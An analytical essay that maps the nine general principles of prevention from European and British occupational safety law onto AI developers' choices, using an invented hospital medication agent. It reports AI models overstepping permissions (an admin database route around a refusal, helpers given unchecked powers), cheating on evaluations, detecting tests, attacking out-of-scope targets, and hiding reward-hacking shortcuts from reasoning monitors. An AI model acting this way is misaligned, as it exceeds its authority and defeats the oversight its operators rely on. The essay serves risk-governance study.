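# The general principles of prevention in occupational safety law, applied to AI developers' risk duties

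## The nine principles of prevention and the duty behind them

The general principles of prevention are nine rules in European occupational safety law on how employers must protect their workers. They appear in Article 6(2) of Directive 89/391/EEC, the EU's *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* (1989), usually known as the Framework Directive. Great Britain copied them into Schedule 1 of *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* and has kept them since leaving the EU. Neither list mentions artificial intelligence, but a company that builds an AI system has much the same choice as a factory owner with a dangerous machine, who can do without the machine, redesign it, fence it off, or tell people to be careful around it. The nine principles partly settle which of these options to try first.

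Safety law separates hazard from risk. A hazard is something with the potential to cause harm, such as water on a staircase. The risk is the probability that the harm occurs, combined with its severity. In plain words, employers must:

- (a) Avoid risks. A firm that washes windows from the ground with a long pole sends nobody up a ladder.
- (b) Evaluate the risks they cannot avoid.
- (c) Combat risks at source. If the steps are slippery, treating or replacing them is better than putting up a warning sign. The example comes from HSE's *Management of health and safety at work* (2000), a guide by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.
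- (d) Adapt the work to the individual, especially in the design of workplaces and the choice of equipment and methods. The wording singles out monotonous work and work at a fixed pace, so an employer might let packers set the speed of their own conveyor belt.
- (e) Adapt to technical progress.
- (f) Replace the dangerous with something harmless or less dangerous, for instance a solvent-based paint with a water-based one.
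- (g) Develop a coherent overall prevention policy, which has to take in the technology, the way people organise the work, their relations with one another and their surroundings. A hospital that buys hoists for lifting patients, and then rosters too few nurses to use them, has the technology without the policy.
- (h) Give collective protective measures priority over individual ones. A guard rail along the edge of a roof protects everyone up there. A harness protects the roofer who remembers to clip it on.
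- (i) Give workers appropriate instructions.

### Who owes the duty, and how it binds

Employers owe the duty, and they owe it to their workers. Article 6(1) obliges them to take the measures necessary for safety and health, which include information and training. Article 6(2) governs how they do it: they must implement those measures on the basis of the nine principles. Article 6(3) is more concrete. Employers must evaluate the risks when they choose equipment, chemicals or the fittings of a workplace, and whatever they do afterwards must improve protection and reach every level of the organisation. They must consider what a worker is capable of before handing over a task, consult the workforce when they plan new technology, and keep anyone without adequate instructions out of seriously dangerous areas. Under Article 5, hiring outside experts does not relieve an employer of responsibility,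 and neither do the workers' own safety obligations. (Firms that design or supply equipment have separate duties.)

A directive binds member states, which must turn it into national law and may go further. Britain implemented the Directive through regulations 3 and 4 of the 1999 Regulations. Regulation 3, as made in 1999, requires every employer to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment, to review it when something significant changes, and, with five or more employees, to record the main findings. The assessment must cover employees and anyone else the business puts at risk. In HSE's example, a railway company has to consider its passengers and people at level crossings. This duty is wider than the Directive's, which protects workers. However, under regulation 22, as amended in 2003, non-employees could not sue an employer for breach of the Regulations.

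Regulation 4 requires an employer who implements any "preventive and protective measures" to do so on the basis of the principles in Schedule 1. That phrase covers only the measures that the assessment has identified as necessary for complying with safety law, so regulation 4 does not by itself require an employer to, say, find a safer solvent. Some other provision sets the goal, the assessment identifies the measures needed to meet it, and the principles guide how the employer chooses and designs those measures. An employer whose assessment correctly finds that no measure is necessary has nothing to apply the principles to. HSE's guide described them as "general principles rather than individual prescriptive requirements", for employers to apply wherever that is reasonable.

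### Is the list a hierarchy?

The list of principles opens with avoiding risks and closes with instructing workers, so it resembles the hierarchy of controls, a five-level ranking used by safety professionals. Elimination removes the hazard. Substitution replaces it with a lesser one. Engineering controls put something physical between people and the hazard, such as a machine guard or an extractor fan. Administrative controls change how people work, through procedures, training and signs. Personal protective equipment comes last. The upper levels work even when people are tired or careless, but the lower ones depend increasingly on everyone behaving as planned.

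Setting the two side by side shows how loosely they fit.

| Hierarchy of controls | Closest principle of prevention | Place in the Directive's list |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Avoiding risks | 1st |
| Substitution | Replacing the dangerous | 6th |
| Engineering controls | Combating risks at source; collective measures | 3rd and 8th |
| Administrative controls | Instructions to workers | 9th |
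| Personal protective equipment | None of its own; as an individual measure it yields to collective ones | 8th |

The clearest mismatch is substitution, which professionals rank second but the Directive lists sixth, after technical progress. Several of the principles would not fit in any ranking of safeguards. Evaluating risks, keeping up with technology and having a coherent policy help an organisation choose safeguards well, but are not safeguards themselves.

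The wording sets an express order in only two places. Evaluation applies to risks that "cannot be avoided", so avoidance has to come first, and collective measures have "priority" over individual ones. A third ranking is arguable, because "combating the risks at source" suggests a preference for dealing with causes over effects, and HSE's guide made this explicit by contrasting it with "palliative measures". Those who have restated the list seem to give little weight to the rest of its order. Ireland's version, in the Irish Statute Book's *General Principles of Prevention*, puts collective measures seventh and the prevention policy eighth, the reverse of the Directive. HSE's paraphrase left out substitution and added an item on safety culture, which suggests that HSE did not read the list as a hierarchy of controls, where substitution comes second.

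The list is therefore partly ordered. An employer who hands out harnesses where a guard rail was feasible goes against the text of Article 6(2). Writing a new procedure before looking for a safer solvent goes against professional practice, and perhaps against the principle of tackling risks at source, but the article does not expressly put substitution ahead of instructions.

### Adapting to technical progress

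The fifth principle, "adapting to technical progress", does not specify what must be adapted. It could mean using new technology to make work safer or updating protection because new technology has changed the work. Article 6(1) supports both readings. It requires employers to be alert to the need to adjust their measures as circumstances change, and to "aim to improve existing situations". An employer who installed good safeguards ten years ago and has not looked at them since is in breach of Article 6(1). The British duty to review the risk assessment has a similar effect.

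In Irish law, the principle is the narrower one of adapting *the place of work* to technical progress, which applies more clearly to a ventilation system than to a new way of organising shifts.

HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own inspectors, treats it as a fallacy that the law demands continually rising standards. Employers should review from time to time what controls have become available, but they do not automatically have to adopt the best one on the market or a standard that a few firms have adopted voluntarily. Modernising old plant may cost too much for the safety it brings, though a partial upgrade may still be required. Employers should strengthen their controls if sound evidence shows that a hazard is worse than people thought, and may relax them if it shows the hazard is milder.

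### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

That guide depends on the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", which recurs throughout British safety law. Section 2(1) of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 uses it to limit employers' duty to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees. Regulation 4 does not contain the phrase, but it governs measures that employers take to comply with other duties. Many of those duties do contain it, so the limit applies indirectly.

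The usual definition comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision that predates the Act. A miner had died when part of an underground roadway collapsed on him, and his widow sued. The Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to *Reasonably Practicable*, a case-law briefing on the Barbados government's labour site. The Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to make the roof and sides secure. An owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable, according to CASCAIDr's summary of *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017).

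Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. If there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice, the owner has discharged the burden.

This test is stricter than it sounds. The employer bears the burden of proof and, as HSE reads the test, must adopt a safeguard even if it costs more than the benefit it brings, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate if it spared five people bruised knees, but plainly not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150. HSE admits that there is no formula for cases between these extremes, and in most cases its inspectors compare what an employer does with recognised good practice. Where there is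 no established good practice, which HSE says may be true of new technology, they fall back on first principles and sometimes on a formal cost-benefit analysis.

*Edwards* was a personal-injury claim. SHP Online's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in the safety trade press, points out that it was neither a criminal case nor a case under the 1974 Act. The British government nevertheless used the *Edwards* test to defend that Act before the EU's highest court. It added that British courts apply the test objectively, regardless of what the particular employer can afford.

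That defence came in the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007). The European Commission argued that the British phrase breached the Directive. Article 5(1) requires employers to ensure safety "in every aspect related to the work", with no mention of practicability, and the only exception, in Article 5(4), concerns unforeseeable or exceptional events. A recital adds that safety "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations", whereas the British test weighs cost. The Commission also thought the drafting history supported its case, because Britain and Ireland had asked for a practicability clause during the negotiations and the working party had refused.

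The Commission mostly argued that an employer must answer for every accident, whether or not he was at fault. The Court found no such liability in Article 5(1), which sets out a general duty of safety and specifies no form of liability. The refusal to add the clause did not prove otherwise. The more interesting question was whether the phrase weakens the duty itself. On that, the Commission had conceded that employers need not create a zero-risk workplace and that an assessment may show some risks to be too small to need any measures, but it failed to explain clearly what the duty did require. Since the Commission bore the burden of proof, the Court dismissed the action. The Court held only that the Commission had not shown an infringement. It did not approve the British standard, though people sometimes read the judgment that way. A better-argued case might have forced it to decide how far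 cost may limit the duty.

### Compliance and effect

Official reviews provide fair evidence of whether employers assess risks but poor evidence of whether the law has made work safer. The European Commission's *Ex-post evaluation of the EU occupational safety and health Directives* (2017) covered the Framework Directive and 23 related directives for the years 2007 to 2012. It relied heavily on a 2014 survey in which 76% of establishments reported carrying out risk assessments, ranging from 69% of those with five to nine workers to 96% of those with more than 250. The evaluation graded compliance with six common duties, including risk assessment, training, and consultation of workers. Compliance was weakest for consultation. Choosing safeguards in line with the nine principles was not one of the six duties, so a firm that assessed every risk but responded to each with only a warning sign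 would have scored well.

In the 15 countries with the longest records, the rate of non-fatal accidents fell by 54.3% between 1994 and 2012, and the rate of fatal accidents by 61.8%. The European Commission could not determine how much of this was due to the directives, because no comparable group of countries had gone without them, nobody had planned an evaluation when the EU adopted them, and labour markets and working methods were changing at the same time. Recessions also affect injury rates. In a British model, the economic cycle accounted for about 10% of the fall in injury rates between 2007/08 and 2009/10. Most people the evaluators interviewed thought the directives had worked, but at EU level employers were the most favourable and workers the least.

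Disease is a harder case than accidents. The evaluators found no appreciable reduction in muscle and joint disorders. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2021) includes an estimate of 100,000 deaths a year from occupational cancer, but cancers develop so slowly that many of these deaths may result from exposures before the directives.

The newest figures come from EU-OSHA's *First findings of the Fourth European Survey of Enterprises*, for which the EU's workplace safety agency surveyed more than 41,000 establishments in 30 countries in 2024. Of those in the EU, 76% reported regular risk assessments, the same share as ten years earlier, although the earlier figure included the United Kingdom. The share was highest in Spain, at 95%, and lowest in Luxembourg, at 46%. Because employers are reporting on whether they obey the law, the figures probably overstate compliance,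 and EU-OSHA warns that they do not indicate the quality of the assessments. In Spain, for example, only 6% of establishments rely mainly on their own staff to carry them out. Among the firms that do not assess regularly, 80% gave as a reason that they already knew the hazards and 78% that they had no major problems, although this is hard to know without an assessment.

Most employers (87%) named fulfilling a legal obligation as a major reason for managing safety. The share who had been visited by the labour inspectorate in the previous three years fell from 49% in 2014 to 40% in 2024. Risk assessments covered the use of digital technologies in 43% of EU workplaces, compared with 62% in Spain and 24% in France.

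## Deciding which AI risks to avoid and evaluating the rest

No published work appears to apply the nine principles one by one to AI developers, so applying them here requires interpretation. Putting avoidance before evaluation still makes sense for a developer. The developer has to identify a hazard before avoiding it, but can often skip the harder job of estimating the risk. A company that never gives an AI agent (a model that takes actions as well as answering questions) access to the payroll does not need to estimate how often the agent would pay the wrong people.

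### What a developer can leave out

The most thorough choice is not to train a capability at all, for example by leaving papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data. This is also the hardest choice, because a model that is good at repairing security flaws will probably be good at finding them, and developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do before they train it.

A developer can instead train the model and not release it. Customers then cannot misuse it, but someone could still steal it, and the developer's own staff will probably want to use it.

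Withholding a tool or a permission is a smaller step and usually costs less. The model keeps its abilities but loses one way of doing damage with them, provided it can't get the same access another way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes two such failures in a simulation of the company's internal coding work. In one, a user asked the model to add fake users to a test workspace. When the normal route refused access, the model opened an administrative connection and wrote the users directly into the database. In the other, a user wanted an hourly helper that would fix failing tests. The model gave the helper permission to take every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off the approval step for all of them. A developer that wants to withhold a permission therefore has to close every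 route to it and stop the model from granting permissions to other programs.

### Halting conditions in company frameworks

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commit the company to certain safeguards once a model reaches a threshold. If the safeguards are not ready, the company must hold the model back until they are. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds called High and Critical. GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says the framework requires safeguards for a model this capable, even for use inside the company.

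Such a halt postpones the risk rather than avoiding it. Nobody is exposed while the model is not running, but the halt starts only after the model has the capability, so the hazard already exists, and the halt ends when the safeguards are ready. An employer who buys a dangerous machine and locks it in a shed until its safety guards arrive has likewise postponed the risk, and could have avoided it only by doing without the machine.

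OpenAI released both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with added safeguards, even though each model had reached a risk threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) as concluding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement.

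A developer cannot decide to avoid a capability it did not foresee, but this excuse becomes weaker each time it is used. A developer whose last model was at the Critical level can expect the next one to be there too, and can decide before training whether to build it.

One of OpenAI's conditions has a different trigger, the loss of a safeguard. The company monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce before they answer or act, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning gives monitors less information than its predecessor's did. OpenAI has promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The promise gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot tell how close the company is to it.

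The best-documented recent restriction was internal to OpenAI. An incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had exposed weaknesses in the company's controls on training and testing. OpenAI tightened those controls, then did so again when it concluded that Astra might reach the Critical level. It made internal use conditional on new alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It also restricted deployment for an initial period before offering the model more widely to staff as a coding agent, and paused workloads until they complied with the new safeguards. OpenAI's account does not give the number of paused workloads or the length of the pauses. These measures were all temporary, and the public release followed.

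A smaller decision in the same document comes closer to avoiding a risk. With its written reasoning switched off, Astra can still do much more than earlier models could, but monitors can read only its actions. OpenAI says it has no current plans to offer that setting. This is weaker than a commitment, but for now customers face no risk from the setting.

### An invented example: the hospital agent

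Suppose a developer supplies hospitals with an AI agent that edits medication orders. All figures here are invented. The agent makes 10 million edits a year, and one in 50,000 harms a patient. At £50,000 each, these 200 harms cost £10 million a year.

The developer then finds that 60% of the edits are to orders that do not need the agent, and removes its permission to edit them. That leaves 4 million edits, 80 harms and a cost of £4 million. The later principles cover safeguards for the remaining 80 harms. The developer could have made this decision without knowing the error rate, because it loses little by removing a permission that nobody needs.

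The drop from 200 to 80 assumes that risk is spread evenly over the orders, which may not be true. If the orders that do not need the agent are the simple ones, and account for only a quarter of the harms, removing the permission prevents 50 harms and leaves 150. Staff may also have to make some of those edits themselves, and they will make mistakes too.

### Evaluating what is left

Evaluation begins with identifying hazards. In *Risk Assessment*, an article for the British safety charity RoSPA, Leathley (2025) advises analysing the task first, because assessors can easily miss hazards if they have not defined the task clearly. For the hospital agent, this means following an order from the doctor to the bedside. A developer who looked only at the agent's output would think of wrong doses, but might overlook that a correct edit could arrive after the nurse has given the drug.

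The next step is to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. The hospital example assumes an error rate of one in 50,000, but the developer would have to estimate that rate, and rare events take many tests to measure. If the agent made 50,000 test edits without causing harm, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 50,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the agent would cause 600 harms a year while it still had the permission. Ruling out a rate above one in 50,000 would take about 150,000 test edits with no harm.

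| True rate of harmful edits | Harms a year at first | Harms left after removing the permission | Cost of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500,000 | 20 | 8 | £0.4 million |
| 1 in 50,000 | 200 | 80 | £4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 400 | £20 million |

Removing the permission cuts the harms by 60% whatever the rate. But if the true rate is one in 10,000, 400 harms remain, which is twice the developer's estimate before it removed the permission. A safeguard that looked too expensive when the developer expected 80 harms to remain might be worth buying when 400 do.

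Some estimates also depend on how the assessor scores the test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the performance of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating.

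The last step is to decide whether the risk is acceptable. British practice sorts risks into those that are broadly acceptable, those that are tolerable if the employer has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable, and those that are intolerable whatever the benefit. The decision depends on more than the size of the risk. Brightmine's *R2P2*, a summary of HSE's approach, says that controls have to reflect uncertainty and err on the side of safety, and that people increasingly expect regulators to consider the ethics of a hazard too. Under this approach, a developer unsure whether its agent causes 80 harms or 400 should plan for something nearer 400.

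### A trial with 153 novices

Most evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from tests of the model alone, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus. The study randomly gave 77 of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to leading AI models and the internet, and gave the other 76 the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks, three of which formed the core sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

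Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though this narrowly missed statistical significance, and they also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

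A developer could not use this trial to show that its model gives novices no help. So few people finished that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. When they pooled all five tasks after the fact, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but its results are as consistent with a moderate effect as with no effect.

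The models are also old. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for frontier models, since newer models make fewer errors in biology and users are getting better at prompting. The models ran without their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), so the trial comes closer to measuring the hazard than the residual risk. But real attackers would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants did not have to do.

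### When the model recognises the test

Good results on a safety test may reveal little about how a model behaves in ordinary use if the model can tell that it is being tested, much as an announced inspection shows a factory at its best. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. A year later, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra had, according to a passage of the system card quoted by Mowshowitz.

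Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had observed were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI says that when a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, the evaluation can be treated much like one whose questions the model saw in training.

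An assessor can correct for a model's suspicions that it is being tested only if the model writes them down. For example, if a model behaved perfectly in the 41.1% of samples where it mentioned the test, and never had such suspicions in real use, its true rate of misbehaviour would be about 1.7 times the measured rate. Nobody knows how to correct for a model that recognises a test without writing so, which Mowshowitz believes GPT-6 Astra already did.

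Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be fake. The result is much less alarming if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is fake. But the institute points out that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated before they overstepped their limits.

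Tests built from real work seem less likely to make a model reason about being tested. When OpenAI simulated deployment using internal coding traffic, Astra reasoned about grading and monitoring less often than in a purpose-built security test, and about as often as in real use. The hospital developer would likewise learn more from past medication orders than from invented patients.

### Unknown hazards and the precautionary principle

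Someone assessing risks in a warehouse can start from a long record of what goes wrong in warehouses. AI developers have no such record for a new model, and some of the hazards that worry them most have never caused an accident. A duty to evaluate risks might therefore produce only guesses.

The British government's Interdepartmental Liaison Group on Risk Assessment, an informal committee of officials from the major departments, issued guidance on applying the precautionary principle to this kind of uncertainty. The principle applies when there is good reason to believe that harm may occur and the risk is too uncertain to assess with enough confidence to make a decision. Officials may then act without waiting for proof, and whoever creates the hazard bears more of the burden of providing evidence. If the same principle applied to AI, a developer that could not estimate a serious risk would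 have to restrict the model or produce better evidence, rather than treat the missing estimate as a reason to go ahead.

The principle is guidance for government. It puts no duty on companies and does not require government to take any particular measure. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which reviews the evidence behind proposed regulations, lets departments decide whether to invoke the principle but expects them to show that their case for intervening is robust and proportionate.

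The principle does not settle what counts as a good reason to expect harm, which is mostly what people who disagree about AI risk disagree about. It also does not determine how much caution is proportionate when the size of the risk is unknown, or what to do when caution itself causes harm. If the hospital agent also catches doctors' mistakes, withdrawing it would harm some patients. The principle is of little help with a hazard that nobody has thought of, because it applies only when there is some reason to expect harm. It therefore addresses only the part of the objection that concerns risks people can name but not measure.

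### Signs of a bad assessment

HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* uses 26 case studies to show how assessments go wrong. JOIFF's *Incident Report*, a publication for industrial emergency responders, lists the common pitfalls, the first of which is carrying out an assessment to justify a decision already made. For an AI developer, the dates would often show this. If the company announced the release in March and finished the assessment in April, the assessment did not inform the decision to release.

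Early test findings can still change the product. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant without the separate biological filters rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. The final report came on 13 November, four days before the release on 17 November, which would have left little time to fix anything found late.

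JOIFF also lists ineffective use of consultants. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them. Apollo gave the short testing time as one reason its results proved little. A company that cited such a test as outside confirmation of safety would be using its consultants ineffectively.

The list of pitfalls also includes using a generic assessment where the job needs a specific one, leaving out people with practical knowledge of the work, and doing nothing with the results. The hospital developer would make the first mistake if it reused the underlying model's safety report, which does not cover medication orders, and the second if it consulted no nurses or pharmacists. If it did nothing with the results, that would be easy to see from the file, which would contain a carefully calculated error rate but no sign that anyone had considered removing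 a permission.

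## Choosing safeguards, from the source of the risk to instructions for users

After the developer removed the unneeded permission, the hospital agent still caused 80 harms a year. Five of the nine principles concern how to prevent them: combating risks at source, replacing what is dangerous with something safer, putting collective measures before individual ones, giving instructions, and adapting to technical progress.

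### Filtering the training data

If a model learned something dangerous from text, the source of the risk is the training data. A developer worried about biological weapons can remove the relevant documents before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

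Their main filter was crude. They compiled a list of terms from about 24,000 documents on risky biology and removed every training document that contained at least two of those terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. For the final phase, they also tried a less strict version, in which a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the ones it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

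They then tested the models on harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version that hid the options. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects showed no clear decline.

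Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, can train it further to try to teach it the knowledge that filtering kept out. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models still resisted, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They concede that this is not much in absolute terms, but suggest that a real attacker would find it harder to collect good data.

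Filtering fails when someone gives the model the missing information. The filtered models answered well when given a passage that contained the answer, so a model with web search could look up some of what its developer removed. Filtering also seems to work better on precise facts than on tendencies such as producing abusive text. It would do little for the hospital agent, which harms patients by making mistakes with knowledge it needs. For that agent, the measure closest to the source of the risk is retraining on corrected orders.

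### Better filters

Rapid advances in data filtering show what "adapting to technical progress" might require of a developer. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

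In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of further medical training to catch up with one trained on unfiltered data, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as much, but still only about as much text as twenty books. Both experiments used small models, so they are weak evidence about the largest ones.

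On HSE's reading of that principle, a developer would have to review such methods but not always adopt them. Timing matters more here than in a factory because these methods work during the first and most expensive stage of training. Applying one to a finished model means building the model again, but a developer about to train a new model could adopt one much more cheaply. The developer would also need evidence that the new method works. For example, O'Brien and colleagues tried adding documents with false biology to the training data, but this often increased the filtered models' scores on the test of risky knowledge.

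### Narrower models

Substitution would mean using a less capable model where a general one is unnecessary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by an industry body for large AI developers, suggests distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. The distilled model might be good at medical diagnosis but lack the knowledge needed for biological weapons. The Forum calls this exploratory because users might be able to reconstruct the missing capability and a developer would have to maintain several models.

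The hospital developer could replace its agent with a model that proposes only a new dose or time. This would rule out errors such as switching the patient to a different drug. But the narrower model might not read the doctor's letter that mentions an allergy, so the developer would have to assess the substitute as carefully as the original.

### Checks for everyone, warnings for each user

The closest thing to a guard rail is a check that the provider runs on its own servers for every customer. It might be a safety classifier or a program that rejects impossible doses. If the provider instead makes the check a setting that each hospital must switch on, the check protects only the patients of hospitals that remember to do so.

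Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 safeguards for general-purpose AI. Between 51% and 84% agreed that filtering a model's inputs and outputs is effective. These figures reflect expert opinion in late 2024, not measured effectiveness, and experts who agreed that filtering helps may still disagree about how much.

Developers of open-weight models cannot rely on provider-side checks, because whoever runs the model can delete them. Any protection meant to reach everyone has to be in the model itself, which is one reason research on filtering focuses on open-weight models.

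Instructions are the weakest of these measures. If a reminder on the nurse's screen to recheck each changed dose would by itself prevent 20% of the 80 harms, 64 would remain. The reminder costs almost nothing, and giving instructions is itself one of the general principles of prevention. A developer with better safeguards should therefore still provide instructions, but should not rely on them in place of a check.

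### Why engineers in York put outside checks first

McDermid, Clegg, Jia and Habli, safety engineers at the University of York, have proposed a five-level hierarchy of controls for AI. It distinguishes extrinsic controls, which are safeguards around a model, from intrinsic controls, which are changes inside it. Conventionally engineered checks outside the model rank first, and intrinsic controls rank fourth, below human control. In the hospital, a simple program that compares each dose with the maximum for that drug and body weight would be at the top, and retraining the agent would be near the bottom.

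This conflicts with "combating the risks at source", which suggests fixing the agent before building anything around it. The York engineers' reason is that engineers can produce good evidence that external checks work. An engineer can read the code of a dose check and test it at every limit. A model's behaviour comes from its training examples, and nobody can yet read the trained model in the same way. Testing alone cannot provide the very high confidence that safety-critical systems need. The Frontier Model Forum similarly explains that developers rely more on safeguards added after deployment because they can implement and assess them more reliably.

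The York order seems right for retraining, because a developer cannot confirm that retraining has removed the source of the risk. The developer knows only that the agent made fewer errors on the orders in the test, whereas a firm that switches to water-based paint knows that the solvent is gone. The argument is weaker against source-level measures that the developer can verify, such as removing a permission.

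Outside checks also need a rule to enforce. A dose limit will stop a tenfold overdose but not a normal dose of the wrong drug. No short program can recognise every request for help with a weapon, so the outside check is often another AI model, which loses much of the assurance that a simple program would provide.

The York engineers themselves doubt whether human control belongs above changes to the model. The hospital example suggests why. Checking each of the 4 million edits for 30 seconds would take pharmacists about 33,000 hours a year. If one edit in 50,000 were harmful, a pharmacist checking edits 35 hours a week would see a harmful one about every 12 weeks, and few people stay alert for something that rare. Human control makes more sense for a small number of unusual orders, if the developer can identify them.

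### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training can also remove the signs of a problem without removing the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of earning a good grade without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

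Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the fuller account from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common during the run. If shortcuts themselves increased by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the model's reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty led the model to mention them less often. The percentages come from a small run that was not part of any production model, so they may not carry over to other models.

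A developer that tracked only the wording would have recorded a large improvement while the risk grew. The hospital developer could make the same mistake if it retrained the agent to write reassuring explanations and then measured the risk by counting the worrying ones. To claim that retraining halves the harms, it needs evidence that the training did not target, such as pharmacists' reviews of the finished orders.

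### Do higher-ranked safeguards work better at work?

Workplace research moderately supports preferring physical safeguards to advice. In a 2022 systematic review of about a hundred studies of accident prevention, Dyreborg and colleagues found larger effects in programmes that combined several measures, particularly when these included engineering controls. Because the measures were combined, the review cannot show how much the engineering controls achieved on their own. In a 2012 review of trials of safety training, Robson and colleagues found strong evidence that training changes workers' behaviour but too little evidence to tell whether it reduces injuries and illness.

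These findings favour a dose check over an on-screen warning. They don't help in choosing between a dose check and retraining, because factory machines have had no equivalent of retraining. The York ranking of those two options depends on the engineering argument about assurance.

### What the hospital's safeguards cost

Suppose retraining cuts the 80 harms to 40. A dose check for all hospitals would then stop 90% of those, leaving 4. As before, the check costs £5 million a year and each harm costs £50,000.

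| When the developer assesses the check | Harms it prevents a year | Benefit | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 72 of 80 | £3.6 million | 1.4 |
| After retraining | 36 of 40 | £1.8 million | 2.8 |

The check is the same in both rows, but its ratio of cost to benefit is twice as high if retraining comes first. Under the gross disproportion test, a ratio above 1 is not enough to excuse the developer. HSE sets no fixed limit, but its guidance on cost-benefit analysis cites figures that HSE suggested at the Sizewell B nuclear power station inquiry in the 1980s. Under those figures, costs could reach 3 times the benefits for risks to workers, 2 times for low risks to the public and 10 times for high risks to the public.

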